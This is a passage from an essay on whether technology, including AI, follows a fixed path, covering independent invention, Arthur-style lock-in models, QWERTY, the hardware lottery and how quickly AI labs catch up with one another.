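The search for better designs can also get stuck at a design that is better than similar ones but not the best available. Alchian illustrated this with a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can crawl to the top of its own rock, but to reach the top of the mound it may have to climb down first or jump to another rock. If height represents cost, the equivalent is being in a shallow valley with a deeper one beyond the hill.

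Suppose a delivery firm with petrol vans pays £10 per parcel. Buying electric vans without chargers would raise the cost to £12, and building chargers while keeping the petrol vans would raise it to £11. Doing both would lower it to £7. A firm that makes one change at a time and keeps only those that save money will stay at £10. Its present design is a local optimum because the value of each change depends on whether the firm also makes the other.

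*Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (Levinthal, 1997) models organisations with many such interacting features. The interactions make the landscape "rugged", with many separate peaks (Levinthal measures fitness, so higher is better). Which peak an organisation finds depends partly on where it starts, so its form at founding has a lasting effect. With ten yes-or-no features, for example, there are 1,024 possible designs. In the extreme case where changing any feature gives a completely unrelated cost, each design has a one in eleven chance of being cheaper than all ten of its neighbours, so there are on average about 93 local optima, only one of which is the best.

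Competition between firms helps, because firms start in different places and the market can compare their results, but only at a given moment. *Myopia of Selection* (Levinthal and Posen, 2007) studies how well selection weeds out weaker organisations while they are still changing. A firm that searches in a consistent way can still get uneven results, so a firm with a good long-run method can look weak in the year when its money runs out. Firms also have a reason to search too little. In the draft essay *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Cunningham imagines farmers who can watch one another's fields. Each would like a neighbour to try the risky new method, so a million farmers may all grow crops the same way when it would be better if some experimented.

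People can sometimes foresee gains that lie beyond an initial loss, however. The delivery firm can work out the cost of vans and chargers together and borrow the money for both. Cunningham gives the example of Newtonian mechanics, which lets engineers judge a bridge before anyone builds it. He expects AI to speed up innovation most where a landscape has this kind of hidden regularity, and little where knowing one point doesn't help predict the others. Investors also fund firms through years of losses because they expect profits later. Clark described tens of billions of dollars going into AI in 2025, which is hard to explain as a response to the slope at that moment.

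*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* combines planning and selection in a two-level model. Managers plan quickly and may be wrong, while bankruptcy slowly tests their plans against real results. The slower the test, the more their plans can differ. For example, an investor who can bear ten years of losses can support a technology that the market would otherwise have eliminated in two.

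Foresight therefore has mixed implications for the autonomy thesis. It helps people escape poor local optima, which makes them more likely to reach full automation if that is the global optimum. But it also makes the route depend on what investors believe. If they expect AI that assists workers to earn more than AI that replaces them, they will fund better assistants, and replacements may come later.

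### What "nobody is steering" can mean

In the two-design example, no customer or seller decided which design would win. The same design would have won with different people, as long as the growth rates stayed the same. This is a real kind of autonomy, and Alchian's model explains how it can arise even among people who are all trying to do something else. People may still be able to influence the growth rates, just as whoever moved the petrol steered the traffic from Chicago even though the travellers didn't.

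*Technological progress* treats laws as walls that people build across a natural terrain and subsidies as stairs. Its rough guess is that over decades the terrain has at least several times as much effect as the walls and stairs. The distinction makes sense for physical difficulty, since no law changes how hard it is to fly faster than sound, but it makes less sense for profit, which depends on laws from the start. Without contract and property law, there would hardly be a software market. How strongly such rules redirect invention is an empirical question.

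The engineer Edward Lee comes close to the autonomy thesis in *Are We Losing Control?*, where he describes software engineers as agents of mutation in a Darwinian process. He quotes the French philosopher Alain, who wrote of Brittany's fishing boats that badly made ones sink and nobody copies them, so it is "the sea herself who fashions the boats". Lee concludes that people never had control of technology but can nudge it with incentives and penalties for users as well as makers. Unlike the sea, market selection depends on conditions that people can change. If insurers refused to cover boats without life rafts, for example, more boats would soon carry them.

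The best reply for the autonomy thesis is that competition also acts on whoever sets the rules. Suppose two countries start with equal markets for the two designs, and only one adopts the liability rule. After twenty years, the market in the country without the rule is about ten times as large. If size brings military or economic power, the country with the rule has a strong reason to drop it. But the growth figures leave out the damage that A does, which falls mostly on the country that allows it. Countries, unlike firms, also rarely disappear. The liability rule therefore survives until the country's own government decides to repeal it or a stronger rival decides to force the repeal.

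## Do inventions appear as soon as they become possible?

Selection can only spread designs that somebody has already made, so the case for a fixed future also depends on inventions appearing as soon as they become possible. Barnett and colleagues rely on two historical patterns to support this. Independent inventors often make the same thing at about the same time, and societies with no contact end up with similar tools. One of their best examples is from 1886, when Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out how to extract aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it.

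Kelly suggests that if such coincidences show convergence, rerunning history would produce a very similar sequence of inventions every time. But the fact that two people devised a telephone in 1876 shows only that the telephone was within reach that year. It doesn't show that the telephone had to come before the phonograph of 1877, or that people invented every other device that was within reach.

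### How often do people invent the same thing twice?

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the classic list of discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They found 148 in histories of science and technology, and they included cases where one person came long after the other. The list includes Mendel's 1865 work on heredity, which three botanists repeated in 1900, and a principle of hydrostatics that it credits to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, about eighteen centuries apart. A gap that long doesn't support the idea that inventions appear as soon as they become possible.

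Another sociologist, Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called these cases "multiples" and also counted rediscoveries made years later. He thought discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem, because of social needs or developments within the science. That attention is partly a matter of choice, since governments and companies decide which problems to pay people to work on.

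Barnett and colleagues quote Merton as saying that multiples are the dominant pattern in science and that discoveries made only once are what need explaining. A blog post on Merton, *Classics in Historiography of Science*, quotes more of the 1961 passage, in which Merton hypothesizes that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". The post also gives one of his better pieces of evidence. Other scientists repeated many discoveries that Henry Cavendish had made but that remained unknown after his death, so they can't have taken the ideas from him.

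The law professor Mark Lemley went further in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), writing that surveys of hundreds of significant new technologies show that separate teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. He included "pioneering" inventions, meaning those that create a market, open new opportunities in existing ones or make current technology obsolete. His examples are good ones. Eight people have some claim to the steamboat, and Edison's contribution to the light bulb was a better filament for a lamp that others had developed. But Ogburn and Thomas's list of 148 inventions can't support "almost all", because they collected only multiples and so didn't measure what share of inventions are multiples.

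Estimating how common independent discovery is requires counting the discoveries made only once, too. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers studies that do this. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If people are on average halfway through a project, that implies a risk of about 2.5% per project. Structural biologists deposit their protein models in a shared database before publication, usually in confidence, so the database shows who was working on what. More than one team had independently worked on 2.9% of the proteins. The rate for American patents is far lower, at about 0.02%. Between 1998 and 2014, the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, compared with some 6.3 million successful applications.

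The writer Brian Potter got a very different answer for famous inventions. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, took about 190 inventions from a Wikipedia timeline, all dating from 1800 to 1970, and looked for other inventors. He counted three kinds of duplicate:

- A description of the idea, if it included a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, though he almost certainly couldn't have built one with the materials he had.
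- A serious attempt to build the thing, even if it failed.
- A success or near-success.

Potter found a duplicate of some kind for 105 of the inventions (55%), and more than one success or near-success for 72 (38%). He tried to leave out copies. For example, he didn't count Thomas Hancock's vulcanised rubber, because Hancock apparently began work on the process only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Other cases required judgement. Potter wasn't sure whether Elisha Gray's telephone, perhaps the most famous duplicate, was a serious attempt or only a description.

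Differences in importance probably explain most of the gap between 2% and 38%. In the protein data, papers on structures that more than one team had found received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Clancy works out how likely it is that somebody else will make a discovery if its first discoverer gives up. If the annual chance is 2–3%, more likely than not nobody will make it in the next twenty years. If it is 10%, the chance of a twenty-year gap drops to 12%. He concludes that the main technologies are robust to the loss of a first discoverer, but the smaller ones that branch off them are not. He worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

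This partly supports Barnett and colleagues. A machine able to do any job would be obviously valuable, even without hindsight, so many people will try to invent one. There is much less support for the claim that everything else will arrive in roughly the same order and in the same way.

### What chance alone would produce

People can miss many possible inventions even when the rate of duplicates is high. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed this in 1963 with a thought experiment in which a thousand blindfolded people each grab at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. Several people will reach for the same apple, and some apples will be left untouched. The psychologist Dean Simonton later developed the idea and tested it on larger collections of duplicates.

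Suppose each possible discovery has on average λ (lambda) discoverers, who arrive independently of one another. The chance that exactly k people make it follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. If λ is 1, nobody makes 37% of the possible discoveries, exactly one person makes another 37%, and two or more people make the remaining 26%. Price compared these figures with Merton's collection of 261 multiples:

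| Number of discoverers | Expected per 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton's collection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 8 |

The thousand is arbitrary, so only the proportions matter, and those are close except in the last rows. We can also use them to guess how much people missed. In this model, the ratio of triplets to doublets is λ/3. Merton's ratio is 51/179, so λ is about 0.85 and the missed share is about 43%.

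The same calculation applies to Potter's figures. He argues that the high rate of multiple invention suggests progress depends more on broad historical forces than on particular people. But with λ at 1, the model predicts that 42% of the discoveries anyone makes will have more than one discoverer, slightly more than Potter's 38% for successes and near-successes. So chance alone would produce about the same result as his, even if over a third of possible discoveries were never made. His broader count of 55% implies a λ of about 1.4, with about 24% of possible discoveries missed.

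These percentages are rough. The model assumes that every discovery is equally easy to find and equally sought after, but it predicts about one case with six or more discoverers, and Merton has eight. This suggests that some problems attract more people than others, in which case the missed discoveries would mostly be ones that few people were looking for. The lists also undercount potential discoverers, because nobody has a reason to reinvent something once it is well known.

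Misses needn't be permanent either. If a second thousand people reach into the tree, λ rises to 2 and the missed share falls to 14%, and a third thousand brings it down to 5%. The model therefore fits well with the idea that people get to most things eventually, but not with a fixed order, since luck decides which apples people pick first.

### Inventions that came late

A more direct test is to compare when an invention first became possible with when people made it. Potter did this for a wide range of inventions with help from Anthropic's model Claude and found that most could not have come much earlier, according to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026). The aeroplane needed an engine that was powerful for its weight, and such engines date from about 1880. The earliest feasible date for powered flight was therefore the late 1880s, about fifteen years before the Wright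 brothers flew in 1903.

This is good evidence for the autonomy thesis, with two qualifications. First, a study of this kind includes only inventions that somebody eventually made, so it leaves out any useful device that has been possible for over a century but that nobody has thought of. Second, whether a delay counts as short depends on the purpose. Fifteen years is short in the history of flight, but it would be valuable to anyone who wants time to prepare for full automation.

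Claims that an invention was long delayed need just as much care. Jason Crawford, who writes The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, warns that it isn't enough to show that the main components existed. Every necessary part, material and manufacturing process must have been available, and the invention must have been reliable and cheap enough to be practical. In *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, Crawford (2022) adds that an invention also needs a market, so its lateness is puzzling only if it was both technically possible and wanted.

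Semaphore signalling shows how much this second condition matters. The French towers of the 1790s passed messages across the country with movable wooden arms, which operators read through telescopes. Telescopes had existed since 1608, and Robert Hooke described a similar signalling system to the Royal Society in 1684, so both the parts and the idea had been available for over a century. The towers were built once a revolutionary government at war was willing to pay for them. Counting demand as a prerequisite makes it easier to say that inventions come promptly, but it also makes their timing depend on what governments and customers want.

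One reply is that such delays no longer happen, because there are now so many more researchers. Lemley cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr for a similar argument, that simultaneous invention becomes more common as more people gain access to the same knowledge. If so, the share of inventions with more than one inventor should have risen in Potter's data, but it hardly changed between 1800 and 1970, and duplicate successes may even have become rarer in the twentieth century. Perhaps the number of possible inventions grew along with the number of inventors, or perhaps news travelled faster, so inventors who had been beaten gave up sooner and left no record of their work. More researchers still seem likely to shorten delays on problems that everyone already regards as valuable.

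### Societies that developed apart

Barnett and colleagues draw their second pattern from the meeting of the Spanish and the Aztecs in 1519. After more than 10,000 years of separation, both peoples had irrigation, terraced fields, dyed cotton cloth, currency, tax officials, stone monuments and the number zero. Much of this is sound. Farming and writing did arise independently in the Old World and the Americas.

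Some of the other items are weaker. Spain borrowed its zero from India by way of Arab scholars. Barnett and colleagues credit both peoples with standing professional armies, but most Aztec soldiers were commoners called up for campaigns, with a smaller body of elite warriors. The list also leaves out what the Aztecs lacked, such as iron tools, gunpowder and ocean-going ships, and those differences decided much of what happened next.

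The wheel, which Barnett and colleagues say separate civilisations developed independently, is an awkward example. In the Old World, wheeled vehicles appear across a wide area within a few centuries of 3500 BC, so it is hard to tell whether they were invented several times or invented once and copied quickly. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals, so the idea seems to have occurred to people on both sides of the Atlantic, but there is no sign that anyone in the Americas built a cart before Europeans came. The lack of horses and oxen is a plausible reason. The wheel may have been inevitable in Kelly's weak sense, that somebody makes it once, but it was not inevitable in the strong sense, that it comes into general use, at least not in the Americas in the five thousand years between the first Old World vehicles and Columbus.

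A more general problem is how to choose the societies to compare. In *No True Scotland*, an essay from a series on technological contingency and AI, Maas observes that people tend to recognise a civilisation by its stone monuments, roads and armies. If those things define a civilisation, it is circular to conclude that all civilisations have converged on them. Cahokia, in North America, was a complex and dominant hierarchical society without any writing system. Stone buildings are also much more likely to last than wooden ones, so societies that built in stone are easier to find and look more typical than they were. In the second century, for example, the Kushan rulers of what is now Peshawar built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall, which eventually burned down after lightning strikes.

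A determinist can answer that only modern societies matter, because capitalist competition pushes technology along a path. Heilbroner took roughly this view in a later essay that Maas quotes, writing that technical change before capitalism looks more contingent. Maas replies that historians still disagree about whether coal, population, printing or a culture of improvement caused the Industrial Revolution, so nobody can say which earlier technologies were on the path to it. A simpler difficulty is that excluding premodern societies also excludes the Aztecs.

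Wars that divided modern scientists provide a fairer test. Clancy describes how, during the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to work from the enemy side fell by 85%. The topics of the two sides' papers, judged by their titles, then moved further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subfields that Americans barely studied. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis got help with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years, even though he had asked everyone in America who might have known the answer. Clancy is less sure that the big results diverged. Soviet ideas do not seem to have transformed American mathematics when they arrived, perhaps because the most important ones had already crossed the border or because both sides had found them.

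In a longer essay, *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy takes a middle position. He thinks people can greatly affect the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major paradigms tend to appear eventually. A related compromise is that the broad course of technology converges while its uses and beneficiaries vary. Printers in China had movable type by the eleventh century, some four hundred years before Gutenberg, but a script with thousands of characters made it much less useful there than in Europe.

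The course of technology is hard to separate from its uses because each affects the other. Cheap printing in Europe spread the knowledge that later inventors drew on. Laws can also affect the course of technology over a few decades. Lemley reports an argument that James Watt's broad patent on the steam engine drove rivals back to high-pressure steam, which people had considered obsolete, and that this design made steam engines practical. Many people were working on steam engines, so some engine was probably coming, but the patent influenced which kind they worked on.

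### How fast AI labs catch up with one another

For AI, Barnett and colleagues cite the two-year lag before GPT-4, which they inferred from Nvidia's revenue. But revenue depends on demand for chips, so the lag measures how quickly a company used the chips once customers had paid for them. It doesn't show that the chips had to arrive when they did.

Rivals took about a year to match GPT-4 after its release in March 2023, and they matched the next major advance faster. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available "reasoning" model, which works through many intermediate steps before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later, and Google followed in December. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI's release, DeepSeek published its full R1 model and described how it had trained the model.

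Much of this apparent multiple discovery may be diffusion, the spread of an invention from one place to others. OpenAI kept most of the details private, but it announced that it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts, and that the model's results improved when it spent longer on a problem. Anyone could also pay to try it. Rivals therefore knew roughly what the approach was and that it worked, so their position was closer to that of Hancock, who had a sample of Goodyear's rubber, than to that of Hall and Héroult. But in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI's release, DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning method it would later use for R1, so it was at least heading in the same direction.

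The four-month lag doesn't show which explanation is right, because the observed dates would be the same under either. If DeepSeek would have finished R1 in January 2025 whatever OpenAI did, then OpenAI could have delayed reasoning models by only four months by holding back. But if DeepSeek and everyone else would have pursued other ideas until 2028 without OpenAI's example, holding back would have delayed the technology by more than three years.

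Fast copying does show that a company can't keep such a technology to itself for long after releasing it. That supports the view that refusing to join in achieves little after the first release. But refusing before the first release may achieve a lot. If rivals depend on the leader to show them what works, a decision by one or two frontier labs could change the timing for everyone. Such a decision would hardly matter if the inventors were truly independent.

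Dated internal records from several labs could help settle the question, as the confidential deposits in the protein database did for structural biology. They would show which teams were already training reasoning models before September 2024 and which started only afterward.

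## Can early accidents lock AI into one design?

When rival labs quickly copy the first approach that works, they may all keep improving it even if a better one exists. Economists call a process path-dependent if its outcome depends on early events as well as the merits of the options. Such a process can end in lock-in, where switching to another technology costs too much for any single user or firm. In lock-in, a firm is stuck because of what others have already chosen, whereas on a rugged landscape it gets stuck because of where its own search began. If AI development is path-dependent, it may have several possible endpoints, unlike the stream that Barnett and colleagues describe, which has only one.

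### A queue of buyers

The standard model of lock-in comes from the economist Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Two new designs, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses a design and keeps it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. In Puffert's numerical version, in *Path Dependence*, each buyer values their preferred design at 10 and the other at 8, and every earlier adoption of a design adds 0.1 to its value for everyone. The increase could come from makers learning to build the design better, or from more people knowing how to use it.

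At first all buyers choose their favourite, so A's lead goes up or down by one with each purchase, like the score in a coin-tossing game. If A gets 21 ahead, the extra adoptions are worth 2.1, which is more than the 2 that B's supporters lose by giving up their favourite. They then buy A too, its lead grows, and nobody chooses B again. The reverse happens if B gets 21 ahead.

One design is practically certain to take over eventually, but knowing what every buyer wants isn't enough to predict which one. Reaching a lead of 21 takes 441 adoptions on average (21 × 21). If A takes that lead after 441 adoptions, it has 231 buyers and B has 210, so the market looks almost evenly split even though the outcome is already settled.

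Now suppose that more people prefer A. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide to the mathematics, gives a formula for this case. If r is the share of buyers who favour B divided by the share who favour A, B's chance of winning is r²¹/(1 + r²¹). With 51% in favour of A, r is about 0.96 and B still wins about 30% of the time. With 55% in favour of A, B wins only 1.5% of the time. These chances depend heavily on how much each adoption adds:

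| Value added by each adoption | Lead needed for lock-in | Average adoptions before lock-in, if preferences are even | B's chance if 51% favour A | B's chance if 55% favour A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 25 | 45% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 21 | 441 | 30% | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 201 | 40,401 | 0.03% | almost zero |

So accidents matter most when the designs are about equally popular and each adoption strongly affects the next buyer. If preferences are evenly split, persuading one of B's supporters to buy A raises A's chance of winning by 4.8 percentage points at any time before lock-in, but has no effect afterwards. Using an earlier version of the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) concluded that a government with a clear favourite should support it at the outset. Once A leads by 100, even B's natural supporters would need a subsidy of more than 8 to choose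 B.

Some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as engineers use up the best sites for dams. In that case buyers tend to switch to whichever design has fallen behind, so who happened to buy first makes no lasting difference.

### Keyboards, reactors and coal wagons

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985) reports that Christopher Sholes arrived at something close to it by rearranging the keys of his typewriter so that the metal bars would jam less often. By the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals were building typewriters without the bars that jammed. Some of these rival machines had DHIATENSOR in the home row, letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

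David thinks touch typing locked in QWERTY. It appeared in the late 1880s, and instructors taught it on QWERTY machines. Offices bought QWERTY because they could find people trained on it, and typists learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists couldn't easily change their habits, so between 1895 and 1905 the main rival makers began offering QWERTY too. David identifies three conditions for this kind of lock-in: the parts of a system have to fit together, the system gets cheaper to use as it spreads, and people can't easily undo their investments in it.

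David also believed that the market had settled on the wrong keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which the layout designed by August Dvorak repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) replied in *The Fable of the Keys* that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. They eventually found the Navy report, as they describe in *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996). The Navy had measured the two groups of typists differently, in a way that favoured Dvorak's layout, and Dvorak had reportedly run the experiment while owning the patent.

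In a more careful government study in the mid-1950s, ten typists retrained on the Dvorak layout. They needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. After that they improved more slowly than a matched group who practised on QWERTY.

This refutes the Navy's ten-day figure, but not David's history. Puffert, who had assisted David's research, points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never dealt with the role of typing schools. They showed that people using other keyboards also won speed contests and suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that manufacturers did so when QWERTY was taking over. Puffert accepts that switching now wouldn't be worthwhile. He cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives, while Liebowitz and Margolis put the gap at 2–6%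 at most. Someone who types for two hours a day would save about 11 minutes with a layout that was 10% faster. If retraining took 100 hours, the savings would make up for that time after about 550 working days. With a layout that was 2% faster, it would take about ten years. Early accidents may well have determined which keyboard we use, but the resulting loss of efficiency is small.

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled with ordinary water. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argued that this design came to dominate largely because the US Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines. The United States then hurried it into civilian use during the Cold War to demonstrate peaceful uses of nuclear technology, and engineers' growing experience with it made it the sensible choice for the next plant. According to NEI Magazine's *Pressuring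 light water*, gas-cooled reactors had seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. Cowan thought other designs might have turned out better with as much development, but none received it, so the claim depends on engineers' judgement about how they would have performed.

Showing that people are locked in to a worse technology requires comparing it with an alternative at a similar stage of development, or at least having good measurements of what the alternative could do. It also requires showing that the gain would exceed the full cost of switching if everyone switched together, but that nobody would gain by switching alone.

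Britain's small coal wagons nearly meet this standard. Puffert reports an estimate that replacing them and the equipment built around them would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%, with a return to society of about 24%. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old ones were replaced. The small wagons lasted until the government nationalised the coal industry and the railways after the Second World War.

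### The hardware lottery

The computer scientist Hooker (2020) applied a similar idea to AI. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. She argues that this has delayed progress by making good ideas look like failures.

Neural networks benefited from such a lottery. Engineers designed graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw images quickly, mainly for video games. According to *Large-Scale AI in Telecom* (2025), people realised in the 2000s that the same chips could do the matrix multiplications used in neural networks. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two of them takes many simple calculations, which a GPU can do at the same time. *Path Dependencies in Compute* compares two efforts to train a network that recognised cats. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary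 processor cores, and a year later another team managed the same task with two such cores and four GPUs.

The transformer, the architecture behind most of today's language models, suits these chips unusually well. It splits text into short pieces called tokens and uses a step called attention to calculate how they relate to one another. Attention consists mostly of matrix multiplication, and in training a transformer can process a whole passage at once, whereas older recurrent networks had to process it token by token. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes the resulting feedback loop, in which a model that trains efficiently on existing chips attracts better tools, larger versions and more investment, until its dominance looks inevitable even if it is partly a matter of convenience. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues further that processing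 so much at once hides how inefficiently transformers learn from examples. The paper proposes a rival architecture, so its criticism needs an independent test.

*GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) disputes the lottery picture. It argues that brains and artificial networks look different mainly because they run on different hardware, each with its own constraints, and that both work. If so, it makes little sense to ask which architecture would win regardless of hardware, since every architecture needs hardware to run on. But this leaves open whether people have built the right hardware. Graphics chips were cheap and plentiful because of the games market, not because anyone had compared them with all the other ways to build a thinking machine.

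The recent history of alternatives to the transformer fits both views. Attention compares every token with every other, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes about a million comparisons and one of 10,000 takes about 100 million. State-space models such as Mamba instead keep a running summary, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. In 2024 Mamba's designers reworked it to suit GPUs by doing more of the computation as matrix multiplication, which made training much faster.

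By late 2025, Nvidia, IBM and Alibaba had all released hybrids that combine a few attention layers with many layers that need less computation. The Chinese company MiniMax, which had used a more efficient form of attention in most layers of its earlier models, returned to full attention that October. It did so partly because the efficient form did worse on complex reasoning and partly because the software for it was less mature. Only the second reason is a case of lock-in, but it is hard to say how much each contributed, because immature software can also make a design perform worse than it should.

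Another alternative, text diffusion, starts with a rough or masked passage and refines many words at once. Google demonstrated a text diffusion model in 2025. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that if chip makers specialise too heavily in transformers, researchers may neglect text diffusion even if it would be better in the long run.

### Nvidia and its rivals

Nvidia's position among chip makers meets all three of David's conditions. Since 2007 Nvidia has offered CUDA, software that lets programmers use its GPUs for general computing. Programmers have learned CUDA, built libraries on it and tested their code with it. A company that moves to another chip has to replace or adapt much of this work, even if the new chip is just as fast.

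Large companies have managed to use alternatives to Nvidia's chips, however. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designed itself, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia. Chinese companies have had another reason to use alternatives since American export rules restricted their access to Nvidia's best chips. In 2025 Huawei trained Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion adjustable numbers, on 8,192 of its own Ascend chips. These examples show that a well-funded company can do without Nvidia, but they don't show whether it can do so as cheaply.

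But switching from Nvidia to Google's or Huawei's chips doesn't escape the hardware lottery, because those chips are also built around matrix multiplication. A transformer can move between them, while an architecture that needs something quite different would find none of them suitable. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) describes some more radical designs. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 imitated a million neurons on 70 milliwatts, far less power than a light bulb uses. The Cerebras CS-1 of 2019 had a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 400,000 cores. Cerebras found a market by running the same kinds of network as everyone else, but TrueNorth never became a common platform for AI. A blog post from SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, warns that the success of matrix multiplication may conceal the lottery until researchers badly need other hardware and find that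 nobody has invested in it.

### Can enough money break the lock-in?

One argument against lock-in is that a much better AI design would be too valuable to leave unused. A company that spends $50 billion a year on computing would save $10 billion a year with an architecture that needed 20% less computing. The savings would pay for a lot of new software and probably a new chip.

Liebowitz and Margolis made the general form of this argument in reply to another of Arthur's examples, in which everyone has the same tastes. Design A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 0.1 with each adoption. Design B is worth 4 at first but gains 0.3. Each buyer chooses A, so nobody adopts B. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 after the same number.

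If somebody owned B, though, they could sell it at a loss at first. They would have to cover the difference between B's value and 10 for each of the first 20 buyers, a total of 63. If they could then charge for all of B's extra value, they would get their money back by the 41st buyer, and the lock-in would never happen.

The owner has to know in advance how fast B will improve, and delay is expensive. If A already has 100 adopters, it is worth 20, and getting B started costs about 435, nearly seven times as much. Money spent on the leading design also makes it harder for a rival to catch up. Large budgets therefore help labs remove measurable inefficiencies, but help much less in finding an architecture whose advantages would appear only after billions of dollars of work. A lab in a close race may also be unwilling to take two years to find out whether such an architecture is better.

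Researchers can reduce this problem by writing algorithms and tools for chips that are still in development, as *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends. This would also give manufacturers a reason to build the chips. AI could make switching easier too, since coding models can translate software from one chip to another. But *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that AI coding tools are a new source of path dependence, because models, tools, benchmarks and programmers' skills reinforce one another.

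In my judgement — no: the coal wagons are the best guide here.

The financial incentive wasn't enough to get them replaced, because no single owner could make the whole change and collect the savings. AI companies are better placed to make such a change. Google, for instance, designs its own chips, writes the software, trains the models and runs the data centres, so it can change all of them together. Lock-in to the transformer is therefore likely to last years rather than generations, and to end sooner if a rival architecture shows a clear advantage at small scale.

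The same example suggests that lock-in may not prevent full automation. Tools that assist workers resemble design A because they are useful straight away. Agents that replace workers resemble design B if they start out unreliable and improve faster. If the outcome depended only on buyers, the tools might win for good, but investors are already covering the agents' early losses.

### Can a few people change the destination?

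Another objection to a fixed future starts from the fact that a few people and events have far more influence than the rest, a pattern often described as a power law. On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning systems indicated five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm and didn't report an attack. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, another Soviet officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo. If history can depend on one person's decision, the argument goes, many such moments together should make technological paths diverge rather than converge.

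Petrov's case shows that continued technological progress wasn't guaranteed. His superiors might have recognised the false alarm themselves, but a nuclear war could have ended most research for a very long time. Bostrom's conjecture allows for this, since it applies only if scientific effort continues. But it doesn't easily follow that a small group could lead a surviving civilisation to a different set of technologies.

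Whether unusual events add up or cancel out depends on how adoption affects a technology's appeal. A power law in influence makes large shocks more common, but not necessarily permanent. In Arthur's model, when each adoption makes a technology more attractive, a single buyer who places the first 21 orders for A locks the market into A, even if 55% of later buyers prefer B. The US Navy was that kind of buyer for reactors, and a handful of companies now buy a large share of all AI chips. But if a technology gets less attractive as it spreads, even a very large early order eventually makes no difference. And if A is worth 10 to everyone and B is worth 1, and each adoption adds 0.1 to the value of the technology adopted, B needs a lead of more than 90 adoptions to attract anyone.

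In most of the historical cases, a different winner would have led to much the same outcome. The most common railway gauge came from the coal tramways where George Stephenson had worked, and his rivals for the Liverpool and Manchester line proposed rails more than nine inches further apart. If they had won the contract, trains around the world might be wider, but there would still be trains. Steam, electricity and petrol all competed to power the first cars. People would probably have driven cars whichever had won, though a century of electric cars would have made their streets much cleaner.

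The choice of design can also matter a great deal in AI. Today's reasoning models write out their steps in words that people can at least partly read. An architecture that reasoned in long strings of numbers instead might be equally good at replacing office workers but much harder to supervise. A few labs could settle that choice for everyone if they made it before tools and chips were built around one option.

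A small group could change the final outcome only if some alternative could survive competition from full automation. One possibility is an economy whose training, professional licences and software all assume that a person does the job with AI's help. Each firm that adopted this arrangement would make it more useful to the next. It could last if agents were only slightly better than assisted workers, because switching to agents would cost more than it saved. If agents were ten times cheaper, the first firm to switch could pay for the whole change out of its profits.

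## Can taxes, prices and laws favour AI that assists workers over AI that replaces them?

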